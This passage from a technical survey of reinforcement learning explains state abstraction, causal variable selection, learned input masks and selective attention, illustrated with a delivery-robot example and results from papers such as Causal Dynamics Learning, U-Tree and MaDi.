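| Song on the radio | Song | 100 |
| Vase intact | Vase, position | 40 |

The total is 809 probabilities per action, or 4,045 for all five actions. The full transition table had 460.8 million.

The robot also needs less data, because each trial provides an example for all seven small tables. The largest has 60 rows per action. If the trials are spread evenly, the robot can try every row 20 times in 6,000 trials, compared with 960,000 for the full table. At one trial a second, that is 100 minutes instead of eleven days. But this assumes the robot already knows the parents of each variable.

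Irrelevant variables still greatly increase the computation needed for planning. Removing the song, the wall colour and the vase eliminates only 780 of the 4,045 probabilities, but it reduces the number of states that need a value from 9,600 to 120.

The product formula assumes that the variables change independently, given the current state and action. This assumption fails when a robot hands someone a cup of coffee, because the person gains the cup at the moment the robot loses it. Guestrin and colleagues' method can handle such cases by adding arrows between variables within the same time step.

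### Working backwards from the reward

Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, give a procedure for finding the relevant variables. In terms of parents, it has three steps:

1. Start with the variables that the reward depends on.
2. Add the parents, under any action, of every variable in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The delivery robot earns its reward by putting the package down at the desk, so the set starts with position and package. The parents of position are position, door and battery, so the door and the battery join the set. The package adds nothing, since its parents are position and the package itself. On the next pass, the door and the battery have no parents other than themselves, so the procedure stops with position, package, door and battery.

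The procedure leaves out the vase because the vase does not affect the robot's position. The position does affect the vase, but the procedure only follows arrows backwards, from a variable to its parents. If a broken vase left shards that could stop the wheels, the vase would become a parent of position and be included.

Dearden and Boutilier prove that any two states that agree on the chosen variables have the same probability of moving to each group of states. This is one of the two conditions for bisimulation, and the other, equal rewards, also holds if the starting set contains every variable the reward depends on. The running time grows with the number of relevant variables and the length of the action descriptions, not with the number of states.

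They also let a designer start from a smaller set, which gives up some reward in exchange for speed. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes-or-no variables describe its world: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella and whether it is wet. That makes 64 states. At each step the robot earns 0.8 if the user has coffee and 0.2 if the robot is dry.

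If the procedure starts only with whether the user has coffee, it adds whether the robot has coffee and whether the robot is in the office. This leaves 8 states, and computing a policy takes 2% of the time needed for the full problem. The policy chooses an optimal action in all of the 64 original states except one, in which it is raining and the robot could fetch the umbrella before leaving. If the procedure also starts with whether the robot is wet, it adds the rain and the umbrella, and so keeps all six variables.

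That result was partly luck. Once the user has coffee, every action looks equally good in the small model, and the program happened to choose one that keeps the robot indoors. Dearden and Boutilier note that if it had chosen to keep moving between the office and the shop, the robot would have got wet whenever it rained. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.95, their bounds together limit the loss to 4, on a scale where the best state is worth 20.

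Which variables the procedure keeps also depends on how the problem is written. Dearden and Boutilier describe the effect of moving on the robot's location separately from its effect on whether the robot gets wet. If they had listed the combined outcomes instead, the procedure would have added the rain and the umbrella, although neither affects where the robot ends up. The procedure also keeps every variable that has any influence, however slight. They tried ignoring weak influences, but found it difficult to give tight bounds on the resulting loss.

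### When relevance depends on the situation

The door is a parent of the robot's position, but it affects the next position only when the robot is right in front of it. Guestrin and colleagues call this context-specific structure. A decision tree can take advantage of it, but a table cannot, because a table has a row for every combination of the parents' values. For the action of moving forward, the tree first checks whether the battery is empty, then the position, and checks the door only at the one position where it matters. The tree has 12 leaves, while the table has 60 rows.

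In *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt used this idea in structured policy iteration, an algorithm that finds an optimal policy without listing the states. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), they developed it into a family of methods that store the transition probabilities, rewards, policy and values as trees. Each leaf of a value tree stands for a group of states, and the program does one calculation for the group.

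The program builds these trees backwards from the reward. In the delivery example, it starts with a tree that tests whether the robot is at the desk and whether it is loaded. To go back one step, it replaces each test of the next state with tests of the present state. If the robot is one step short of the desk and about to move forward, "will it be at the desk?" becomes "does the battery have charge, and is the door open?" If the robot is five steps away, the answer is always no, so that branch does not need to include a test of the door.

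This is the same backward search as before, except that the program carries it out separately in each situation.

Dividing a task into subtasks is another way to make the relevant variables depend on the situation. In the Taxi task, *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* has a programmer divide the trip into fetching the passenger, delivering the passenger and driving to a given place. For driving, only the taxi's position and destination matter. The taxi is always at the passenger's location after pickup, so the learner can ignore where the taxi started when it estimates the reward for the rest of the trip. With these simplifications, the hierarchical learner stores 632 values, compared with 14,000 without them and 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

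### Simple models with complicated values

A compact model often does not lead to a compact value function. In the delivery robot example, the door directly affects only one position, but a door that is open now is more likely to be open when the robot arrives. With the door probabilities and discount factor of the earlier examples, the value for a loaded robot directly in front of the door is 0.32 higher if the door is open than if it is closed. The difference is 0.17 one step further back and still 0.015 five steps back. An exact value tree therefore has to check the door at every position on the near side.

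Guestrin and colleagues use the example of an administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at each step. Every working machine earns money. If the administrator does not reboot a machine, its chance of working at the next step depends only on its own state and its neighbour's:

| Machine now | Neighbour now | Chance that the machine works next |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.95 |
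| Working | Failed | 0.475 |
| Failed | Working | 0.0475 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.0238 |

These four numbers describe a ring of any size. But failures spread from neighbour to neighbour, so a machine's chance of working ten steps from now depends on the current states of eleven machines. A ring of 40 machines has about 1.1 trillion states, and the exact value depends on all 40 machines together.

Trees are also inefficient when a value is the sum of many small contributions. If 20 machines each earn a different amount, a tree for the total reward needs 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million, while a sum needs only 20 terms. Decision diagrams reduce some of this waste by letting branches rejoin, so that repeated parts are stored once. Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000), in *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams*, used them to solve problems with up to 34 billion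 states.

Guestrin and colleagues instead approximate the value as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. One function might be 1 if a particular machine is working and 0 if it is not. Written out directly, the optimisation problem for finding good weights has a separate constraint for every state and action. Because each function depends on few variables, a program can handle the constraints one variable at a time, which gives an equivalent problem of manageable size. They solved problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states this way. In their comparison, the tree method could be faster when the value function itself had context-specific structure, but its trees became exponentially large on some problems where only the transitions had that structure. The weighted sum requires someone to choose the simple functions, and a poor choice can give a poor policy.

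In the worst case, a factored MDP has no compact policy that comes close to the best one. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues construct such MDPs even with only a few parents for each variable and a reward that depends on a single variable. A policy is compact here if a logic circuit can compute it and the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the description of the problem. This covers essentially every standard representation, including neural networks of that size.

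Their proof uses a game in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has limited computing power and can flip coins. Its memory is the state of the MDP, and the agent plays the prover. Each bit of the verifier's memory depends on only a few other bits, so the MDP is factored. If a small circuit could play the prover well, small circuits could solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. Earlier results had shown only that good policies are hard to compute, so it was still possible that every factored MDP had a short policy that was difficult to find.

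Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a broad class of MDPs. Constant-depth circuits can represent the transitions and rewards with polynomial size, but need exponential size to represent the optimal Q-values. In these MDPs, a description of how the world works can be much more compact than a description of how good each action is. This is a reason to learn a model, although the robot then has the difficult task of working out which actions are good when it plans.

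We can infer little about corridors from these worst cases, because a robot can do well in a corridor with a simple policy. But they mean that even when each variable has only a few parents, there may be no short explanation of why the robot prefers one action to another.

### Learning which variables influence which

So far a designer has supplied the parents. A robot that has to find them from experience could train a network to predict each variable from all the others. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) call this a dense model in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, and give the example of a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model uses the clock and the second door to predict the first door, so its prediction can go wrong if the clock shows a time that never came up in training.

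Their method, Causal Dynamics Learning, tests every possible arrow separately. To find out whether variable i influences the next value of variable j, it compares two predictions of j. One uses the action and all the variables, and the other uses the same information without i. The average advantage of the fuller prediction is the conditional mutual information:

CMI = average of log [ P(xⱼ′ | x, a) / P(xⱼ′ | x without xᵢ, a) ]

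If i adds no information, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0. The method draws an arrow from i to j if the average exceeds a chosen threshold. A similar test shows whether the action influences j.

Testing every pair of variables with separate networks would require a number of networks that grows quadratically with the number of variables. Wang and colleagues instead train one network per variable and hide different inputs from it. Each network learns to predict its variable from all the inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and from those that currently appear to be the variable's parents.

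The test can miss an arrow that rarely matters, such as the one from the door to the delivery robot's position. Suppose the door is open half the time, and the robot tries to drive through it in 1% of its recorded steps. In those steps, knowing whether the door is open turns an even chance into a certainty, which contributes log 2, or about 0.69. In all other steps the door makes no difference, so the average is about 0.007, and a threshold of 0.01 would miss the arrow. A lower threshold might catch it, but it might also let in false arrows, because the networks' estimates are never exact. The data therefore has to include enough of the rare moments when one thing affects another. Causal Dynamics Learning includes a separate policy for collecting useful experience.

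The method then sorts the variables into three types. Controllable variables are those that the action can affect, directly or through other variables. Action-relevant variables are beyond the agent's control but influence controllable ones. The third type is all the rest, which the method drops. For the delivery robot, the position, package, battery and vase are controllable, and the door is action-relevant. Dropping the song and the wall colour leaves 240 states. The vase stays because the method doesn't use the reward, and a later task might involve the vase.

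Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated chemistry environment, where they could vary how the variables influenced each other, and in a simulation of a robot arm moving objects on a table. Its predictions were about as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, whereas the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments. Agents that used the smaller state also learned later tasks from less experience. This is good evidence that removing false dependencies between variables helps a model generalize to new situations, at least when the simulator supplies clean variables.

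The arrows can be called causal only under several assumptions, one of which is that the robot observes everything that matters. Suppose the office radio plays quiet music at night, when few people use the door, and the robot has no clock. The song helps predict whether the door will open, because both depend on the time of day. The test would therefore draw an arrow from the song to the door, and the backward procedure would keep the song. Wang (2026) makes the general point in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* that a useful predictor need not be a direct cause.

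Another assumption is that no two variables carry the same information. The test removes one variable at a time, so duplicate door sensors would produce wrong results, as they would in Jong and Stone's test of single variables. For a robot arm, the designer can't list both the joint angles and the position of the hand, since the angles determine the position.

### One graph for many tasks

Causal Dynamics Learning produces the same set of variables for every task in an environment, so the set can be too large for one task and too small for another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. The car cannot change a traffic light, and the light does not physically affect how the car moves, so Causal Dynamics Learning would drop the light. The car could then not learn to obey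 it.

Their own method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling, keeps one graph of how the world changes and adds a small reward model for each task:

1. Learn which variables influence which, once for the whole environment.
2. For each task, predict the reward with and without each variable, and keep the variables whose removal makes the prediction clearly worse.
3. Follow the arrows of the shared graph backwards from those variables and keep everything found on the way.

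The last step applies Dearden and Boutilier's procedure to a learned graph. Under the method's assumptions, the result is a bisimulation for that reward. The table compares the two methods on three tasks for the delivery robot, assuming both have learned the correct graph.

| Task | Variables the reward needs | States | Are the 240 states of Causal Dynamics Learning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a package | Position, package, door, battery | 120 | Yes, but the vase is unnecessary |
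| Drive to the end of the corridor | Position, door, battery | 60 | Yes, but the vase and the package are unnecessary |
| Deliver only while a certain song is playing | Position, package, door, battery, song | 1,200 | No, the song is missing |

Causal Bisimulation Modeling also changes how the networks make predictions. An object on a table stays still until the gripper touches it and then suddenly moves, and ordinary networks tend to smooth over such jumps. The newer method trains a network to give a high score to the value that actually followed and low scores to randomly chosen alternatives, then predicts the value with the highest score. The researchers found that an existing way of calculating the CMI from such scores often overestimated it, which would add false arrows, and they corrected for two causes of this.

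They tested the method on robot manipulation tasks and on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies to control. The scoring networks identified the true influences more accurately than ordinary networks. Agents using the resulting abstractions learned almost as quickly as agents given the correct variables, and outperformed the competing methods on all tasks.

The reward test has the same weakness as the test for arrows, often in a worse form. The delivery robot earns a reward only when it puts the package down at the desk. Until it has done this, every recorded reward is 0, every variable looks irrelevant, and the method would keep nothing. The shared graph doesn't have this problem because the robot can learn it from any movement. It therefore makes sense to learn the graph first and revise the list of relevant variables as rewards come in.

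### Where the variables come from

All these methods assume that someone has already divided the world into variables. A camera provides pixels, and treating each pixel value as a variable does not work. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, which gives about 151 million possible arrows to test. Causal Dynamics Learning also assumes that variables change independently given the current state and action, which need not hold for images. When the door swings, for example, thousands of pixels change together. Wang and colleagues suggest first learning a small set of separate variables from the images, but that is at least as difficult as finding the arrows.

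One approach is to look for objects. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, a system that takes the output of already trained image networks and uses slot attention to sort it into a fixed number of slots, ideally one per object. It then splits each object's description into a static part, such as colour or mass, and a dynamic part, such as position. Training penalises changes in an object's static part over time and encourages the static parts of different objects to differ.

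FIOC-WM also learns a graph of which objects are affecting each other at each moment. It predicts the next dynamic part of an object in two pieces, one for what the object would do alone and one for the effect of each object currently interacting with it:

dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

Here dᵢ and cᵢ are the dynamic and static parts of object i, and j runs over the objects interacting with it. The formula omits random noise. The graph can change from step to step, so FIOC-WM can learn that the door affects the robot only when the two are close together.

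The system also uses the graph for planning. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first sets the goal of contact between the arm and the kettle, then contact between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy finds the movements to achieve each goal. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion possible graphs, so the high-level policy considers only one or two objects and changes one interaction at a time. In simulated robot tasks, FIOC-WM learned from less experience than other world models and performed better in new situations.

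However, FIOC-WM does not identify which objects matter to the task. It assumes that the ready-made image networks have captured everything the task needs. Part of its training rewards it for reproducing the features of every slot, which encourages it to describe the vase in as much detail as the door. A robot would still need something like the backward procedure to choose between the objects.

Another approach looks for things that act independently. Wang describes FLAM, a model that learns from videos without being told what actions anyone took. Earlier such models infer a single hidden action to explain the change between frames, and they limit how much information it can carry so that it cannot just copy the next frame. This works poorly when many things move at once. If ten people can each make five moves, the single action has to represent almost 10 million combinations. Wang points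 to a demonstration of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive video model, in which people stand still unless a prompt makes them move, and attributes this to the hidden action's limited capacity.

FLAM instead divides each frame into several factors and gives each factor its own hidden action. On simple grid worlds, video games and driving data, it predicted future frames more accurately than models with a single hidden action. It could also change what one agent did without affecting the others.

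The factors FLAM finds depend on how many the designer allows and on how independently things move in the videos. In one test, a green agent and a red agent always took the same actions, and FLAM merged them into a single factor. It separated agents when they acted independently or when more factors were available. A model trained mostly on videos of loaded delivery robots might similarly merge the robot and its package, since they move together while the robot carries it. The reward depends on when they separate, and a graph built on the merged factor would have no variable for whether the robot is carrying the package.

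## Attention that selects what to observe

The methods described so far assume that the robot receives the whole state and then decides which differences to ignore. A robot with one movable camera never receives the whole state, because it has to choose where to look. Selective attention is the choice of which inputs to sense or process, and the robot can choose again at each moment. A state abstraction applied to complete observations can save memory and computation, but selective attention can also reduce how much the robot has to sense.

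However, a robot that looks at one thing may not see others. Suppose the delivery robot sees that the door is open and then turns its camera to a shelf. If people open or close the door with probability 0.2 per step, it is open with probability 0.8 one step after the glance, 0.68 after two steps and 0.54 after five. A robot that remembers its glance can use these probabilities, while one without memory can only assume an even chance.

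McCallum's *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* describes two opposite problems that often occur together. The agent's state space contains too many distinctions because its senses deliver more than it can handle, and too few because crucial features are out of view. The agent can use selective perception to ignore the excess distinctions and memory of earlier views to recover the missing ones.

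### U-Tree

McCallum's U-Tree algorithm learns what to attend to and what to remember at the same time. It works in four steps:

1. The agent records each step of its experience as an "instance", which consists of an action, an observation and a reward. It links the instances in a chain, in order of time.
2. A tree sorts the instances into groups. Each branching point tests one feature of the observation, or the action taken, either now or a given number of steps ago. Each leaf is one of the agent's internal states and has its own Q-values.
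3. Below every leaf, the agent grows trial branches, which sort the leaf's instances by one more test but do not yet affect behaviour.
4. A statistical test compares the discounted future reward of the instances in different trial branches. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the trial branches become a permanent part of the tree, and new trial branches grow below them.

The tree begins as a single leaf, so at first the agent treats all situations as the same. It adds only distinctions that help predict reward, which McCallum calls utile distinctions. These can also depend on the past. For example, one path through the delivery robot's tree might branch on whether the robot is in front of the door and then on what it saw there two steps ago.

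The statistical test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of rewards below a threshold in each group and uses the largest difference over all thresholds. For example, suppose a loaded delivery robot is directly in front of the door, with the desk just beyond, and moves forward whenever it can. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted reward is 0.9 if the door is open and at most 0.81 if the door is closed. At a threshold of 0.85, all the closed-door rewards are below and all the open-door rewards are above, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. If the agent instead splits the same instances by the song on the radio, both groups contain a similar mix of rewards, and the difference shrinks towards 0 as data accumulates.

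Because the test compares rewards rather than preferred actions, it can separate the "rich" and "poor" states in Jong and Stone's example, where the same action is best in both states but the rewards differ greatly.

Some features matter only in combination. Suppose red packages belong at the left desk and blue ones at the right. If both colours and both desks are equally common, neither the colour nor the desk alone predicts the reward. U-Tree can discover such combinations if its trial branches are more than one level deep.

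In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum tested the algorithm on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent steers among faster and slower trucks but cannot control its speed. Four of its five actions only move its gaze. Three look forward, in the lane to the left, its own lane or the lane to the right, and the fourth looks backward in the lane it was last looking at. The fifth action moves the car into the lane it is looking at. After looking ahead on the right, the agent needs two actions to look behind on the left, and the traffic keeps moving in the meantime. The agent loses 10 points when it scrapes past a slower truck and 1 point when a fast truck is honking behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1.

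At each step the agent detects whether a truck is honking and receives a few facts about whatever it is looking at, such as its distance, its colour and whether it is getting closer. The environment has over 21,000 states, and the sensor readings can combine in over 2,500 ways. In some situations the agent needs a memory three steps long. If it always remembered the last three sets of readings in full, it would have more than 15 billion internal states. U-Tree needed 143 and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

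Two hours of programming is a modest benchmark, but the reduction to 143 states is impressive because the algorithm had to learn where to look as well as what to remember. It has more difficulty when the relevant event lies far in the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* points out that McCallum's method starts with no history and extends it step by step, which makes long-term dependencies hard to learn when there are no short-term ones to build on. If the robot hears a desk number at one end of the corridor and needs it ten steps later, remembering only the last two or three steps doesn't help, so the method has no evidence for growing the tree further. The alternative is a recurrent network, which carries an internal vector from step to step and can learn what to keep in it.

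Narrowing attention can also make learning harder. In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013) studied "deictic" representations, which describe objects by their relation to the agent's focus, such as "the block I am looking at". In a simple world of blocks, the agent learned less well with both deictic representations tested than with a full list of facts about every block, although many researchers had expected deictic representations to generalise better. One possible reason is that the agent has to learn where to look before it can learn what to do.

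### One learned weight per variable

U-Tree stores its experiences and runs a test for each possible distinction. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, ask whether a network can find the relevant variables with no separate test at all. They place a mask in front of an ordinary agent and multiply every state variable xᵢ by a weight between 0 and 1:

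masked xᵢ = σ(θᵢ) xᵢ, where σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Each θᵢ is a learned number that starts at 0, so every weight σ(θᵢ) starts at one half. The weights change during training but do not depend on the state, so the song has the same weight wherever the robot is.

The agents use an actor–critic design with two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values that help improve it. Each network has a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Both networks receive the masked variables, but training adjusts the mask using only one of the losses.

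Senapati and Hanna tested the mask on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including walking, swimming and turning an object with a finger. They added 40 distractors to each task. Twenty were random noise, and the other 20 were fixed linear functions of the agent's action. An agent that kept everything it could control would keep these linear functions too, though they are useless. They used three learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and PPO, and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

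All three algorithms consistently did worse with the distractors than with only the relevant variables. The mask closed much of this gap. On an easier reaching task, all but two of the weights ended up close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the weights stayed in between, although the relevant variables still tended to rank above the distractors. On a hopping task, the mask was less sharp with PPO than with SAC. The mask therefore helps the agent learn, but it doesn't reliably identify the variables a task requires, especially if the agent has not mastered the task.

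The mask worked about equally well whether the actor's or the critic's loss trained it, or whether each network had its own mask trained by its own loss. But when both losses trained a single mask, its weights became useless and the agents received almost no reward. Senapati and Hanna infer that the two losses push the weights in conflicting directions. This may be because, according to the theory of abstraction, a variable can affect how good a situation is without affecting which action is best. But that does not explain why performance collapsed so completely, since training might have produced a compromise between the two masks.

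Senapati and Hanna also compared their mask with Causal Bisimulation Modeling, the method of Wang and colleagues described earlier. That method's mask is binary, so it either keeps or drops each variable. Senapati and Hanna found that it came close to their own method on the cheetah and the walker, the two types of simulated body that both papers used, but did much worse on average over all 12 tasks. This comparison used only SAC and taught each agent a single task, so it did not test the main advantage of Causal Bisimulation Modeling, its reusable causal graph. Senapati and Hanna's mask does not describe how the door or the battery changes, and a new task needs a new mask.

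### Why a useless input slows learning

Distractors cause trouble when data is scarce because a useless variable may happen to match the reward in a small sample. Senapati and Hanna show that distractors can also slow learning when data is unlimited. Their example is a linear model that has to learn y = mx + c, where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model also receives a distractor d, which is random between 0 and 1 and unrelated to y. It predicts w₀ + w₁x + w₂d, and the correct weights are w₀ = c, w₁ = m and w₂ = 0.

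With unlimited data, each training step changes the weights by their average update, where η is the step size:

w₀ ← w₀ − η (w₀ + w₂/2 − c)

w₁ ← w₁ − η (w₁ − m)

w₂ ← w₂ − η (w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2)

The distractor has no effect on w₁, but it interferes with w₀. Because d averages one half, it can stand in for part of the constant c. If w₀ is too low, a positive w₂ makes up for most of the shortfall, and the remaining error is so small that training corrects it only slowly.

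Solving these equations shows that the error in w₀ shrinks by a fraction η at each step without the distractor, whereas with it the slowest part of the error shrinks by a fraction of about 0.066η, or 15 times more slowly. At a step size of η = 0.01, halving that part takes about 1,050 steps instead of 69.

The mask multiplies w₂ by σ(θ₂), and training lowers this weight whenever

w₂ (w₀/2 + w₂σ(θ₂)/3 − c/2) > 0

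This usually holds when the distractor has a large influence on the prediction, so the model reduces that influence without anyone labelling d as irrelevant. But it does not hold at every step. If c = 1, w₀ = 0, w₂ = 0.5 and σ(θ₂) = 0.5, for example, the expression is negative and the distractor's weight rises at first. Still, in simulations with 50 random starting points, the masked model converged faster and more steadily.

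The mask helps by changing the path that training takes. It does not change which predictions the model can represent, since a larger w₂ can always cancel a smaller σ(θ₂). How much the distractor slows learning also depends on how the inputs are scaled. If d had mean 0 and variance 1, as x does, w₀ and w₂ would no longer interfere with each other, and all three weights would converge at the same rate. The example therefore proves that a distractor can slow learning even with unlimited data, but not that every distractor does.

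Another experiment tested whether the mask improves value estimates in a nonlinear network. The environment had one relevant variable, two actions and 20 distractors, and was small enough for the researchers to compute the true Q-values. With the mask, the network's estimates were significantly more accurate in most of the 20 states they checked. They also found that making the function σ steeper gives sharper masks, but if it is too steep, training becomes unstable and can produce masks that are sharp but wrong.

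### A new mask for every image

The pixels that show the door change as the robot moves, so a fixed weight per variable does not suit camera images. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) computes a new mask for every image. A small network, the Masker, gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the image by these numbers before processing it further. The critic's loss trains the Masker, so nobody has to label the relevant pixels. The Masker adds only about 0.2% to the agent's parameters. However, the mask does not reduce sensing, because the camera still records every pixel and the Masker processes them all.

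Grooten and colleagues define a pixel as a distraction in a particular state if changing that pixel alone never affects the optimal policy or the optimal Q-values. They conclude that an agent can safely mask distractions, which is true of one pixel at a time but not necessarily of all of them together. A door covers hundreds of pixels, and changing any one of them would leave it plainly visible. Each pixel is therefore a distraction by this definition, yet masking them all would hide the door. The same problem arose with duplicate sensors in the statistical tests described earlier. Training partly avoids this masking problem because the critic's error rises if the Masker hides the whole door.

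The critic's loss trains the Masker to keep relevant pixels, but does little to train it to hide a background that never changes. Grooten and colleagues therefore blend each training image with a random photograph. An irrelevant pixel then varies while the correct value stays the same, so hiding it makes the critic's task easier. They trained agents on six simulated tasks with plain backgrounds and tested them with unfamiliar videos in the background. The table shows the average scores on the harder set of videos.

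| | Without blended photographs | With blended photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| MaDi's mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask by itself made almost no difference, but it added 183 points when the training images varied. The agent learned to ignore backgrounds because they changed during training.

The method also helped a real robot arm with a camera at its tip, which had to move towards a red dot on a monitor. Near the end of each attempt, MaDi averaged 1.95 points per step on a plain screen and 0.74 with videos playing behind the dot. The best competing method in each condition scored 1.38 and 0.47, respectively. MaDi still lost more than half its score with the videos playing.

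Senapati and Hanna found that their fixed mask did better than MaDi's changing mask with SAC and about as well with TD3. They suggest that a mask that depends on the observation may pick up accidental features. But their agents received lists of variables rather than images, and every distractor was useless at every step. These conditions favour a fixed mask, so we can't conclude from this result which kind is better when a variable matters only some of the time.

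### Testing the two kinds of mask on the door

The song never affects the delivery robot's task, so a fixed weight near 0 is right everywhere, but the door's importance depends on where the robot is. With the probabilities used earlier, an open door adds 0.32 to the state's value when the loaded robot is directly in front of it, only 0.015 when the robot is five steps further back, and nothing once the robot is at the desk. A fixed mask has to give the door the same weight in all these places.

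If the robot's model tracks whether the door is open at every position, it has 120 states. If it tracks this only at the position directly in front of the door, it has 66 states, 60 without the door plus 6 more for that position. The smaller model predicts values less accurately during the approach, when knowing whether the door is open could already help the robot.

In the original corridor this does not reduce the robot's reward, because moving forward is a best action whatever the door is doing. To make the door matter for the choice of action, suppose a side passage starts in front of the door and reaches the desk in four moves instead of one. Its value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is better than waiting at a closed door, which is worth 0.58, but worse than going through an open one, which is worth 0.9. If the door is open half the time, the robot's average value when it arrives there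 depends on how it uses its attention:

| What the robot does in front of the door | Average value |
|---|---|
| Sees the door at no cost and takes the passage if it is closed | 0.78 |
| Ignores the door and keeps trying to go through | 0.74 |
| Spends one step looking, then chooses | 0.70 |
| Always takes the passage | 0.66 |

A fixed mask that keeps the door and a changing mask that reveals it at this position both earn 0.78. The changing mask makes fewer distinctions, but the robot has to learn when to use it. A fixed mask that removes the door earns 0.04 less. If looking takes a whole step, as it does for McCallum's driver, the robot does better to skip looking and learn whether the door is open by trying to go through it.

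The side passage also changes which loss could train the mask. In the original corridor, the critic needs the door to estimate values, but the actor can move forward without it. A mask trained by the actor's loss could therefore suppress the door and make the critic's estimates poor. With the side passage, the door is useful to both networks. Senapati and Hanna found little difference between the two losses on their 12 tasks, perhaps because the same variables help with both estimating values and choosing actions there.

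A mask computed from the image alone cannot use information missing from the image. MaDi's Masker processes each frame separately, so although it could learn to reveal a door that fills the view, it could not learn to do so only when the robot is carrying a package, unless the package was also visible.

### Keeping objects and hiding the background

A designer can decide that objects matter and backgrounds do not, instead of having the agent learn a mask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) does this for Atari video games. Its program draws a box around each object and blacks out everything else. One version, the object mask, keeps the object's appearance inside the box. Another, the binary mask, fills the box with a uniform colour, so the agent sees only where objects are and how much space they take up.

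In a shorter paper, *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested how well such agents cope with changes they had not seen in training. The table shows average scores over three random seeds.

| Game and version | Full image | Object mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| Boxing, red and blue boxers | 3 | 45 | 94 |
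| Breakout, original | 153 | 218 | 214 |
| Breakout, red paddle | 8 | 18 | 229 |
| Pong, original | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −10 | 9 | 7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 3,073 | 4,293 | 4,264 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 366 | 405 | 546 |

The binary mask protects the agent against colour changes because it removes all colour. None of the masks helps much with a new maze.

The result for Pong is harder to explain. An agent trained on full images tends to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two move together. The lazy opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, so they no longer do. Masks reduced the resulting loss in performance even though the opponent's paddle was still visible. But an agent that received a list of object positions instead of an image did even worse than one with full images, so having less information cannot be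 the whole explanation. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the image network uses the ball because it tends to relate nearby things, and the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle.

River Raid, in which the player flies along a river, shows the main danger of choosing a mask in advance. The masks hid the river, but agents using them scored about 8,000 points, as many as agents that saw the full image, because they could learn the river's course by playing. When the researchers changed the river, the agents with full images scored about 6,700, while those with masks scored 2,700 to 2,900. The river had seemed irrelevant only because it was always the same. A delivery robot could learn to ignore a wall for the same reason, and then fail after someone moved it.

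### Choosing what to think about while planning

An agent can also observe everything but attend to only a few things when it predicts what its actions will do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took this idea from theories of human conscious attention and tested it in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. The agent treats each of the 64 squares as an object.

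For each action it considers, the agent scores all 64 objects for relevance, keeps the highest-scoring ones, for example eight, and sets the weights of the rest to exactly 0. Its world model uses only the chosen objects to predict how they will change and what reward will follow. The agent then updates its representation of the whole grid with the predicted changes, so it can imagine the next step. Because the selection depends on the action, the agent can attend to the square ahead when it considers moving forward and to something else when it considers turning.

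Each training run generated new layouts in which the agent crossed between the left and right edges. For the main test, the researchers rotated the grids 90 degrees and varied the amount of lava. Planning with eight objects was no better than planning with all 64 on layouts like those in training, but it was clearly better on the rotated layouts at every level of difficulty, averaged over 20 runs. This suggests that selecting objects helped the agent learn rules that hold in new places, although the evidence comes only from simple grid worlds that already divide the scene into squares.

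The agent's value estimates did not transfer as well as its model. On the turned layouts, it did better when it explored imagined futures at random than when it followed the ones it rated most promising. Attending to the right objects therefore did not ensure that the agent could judge which outcomes were good.

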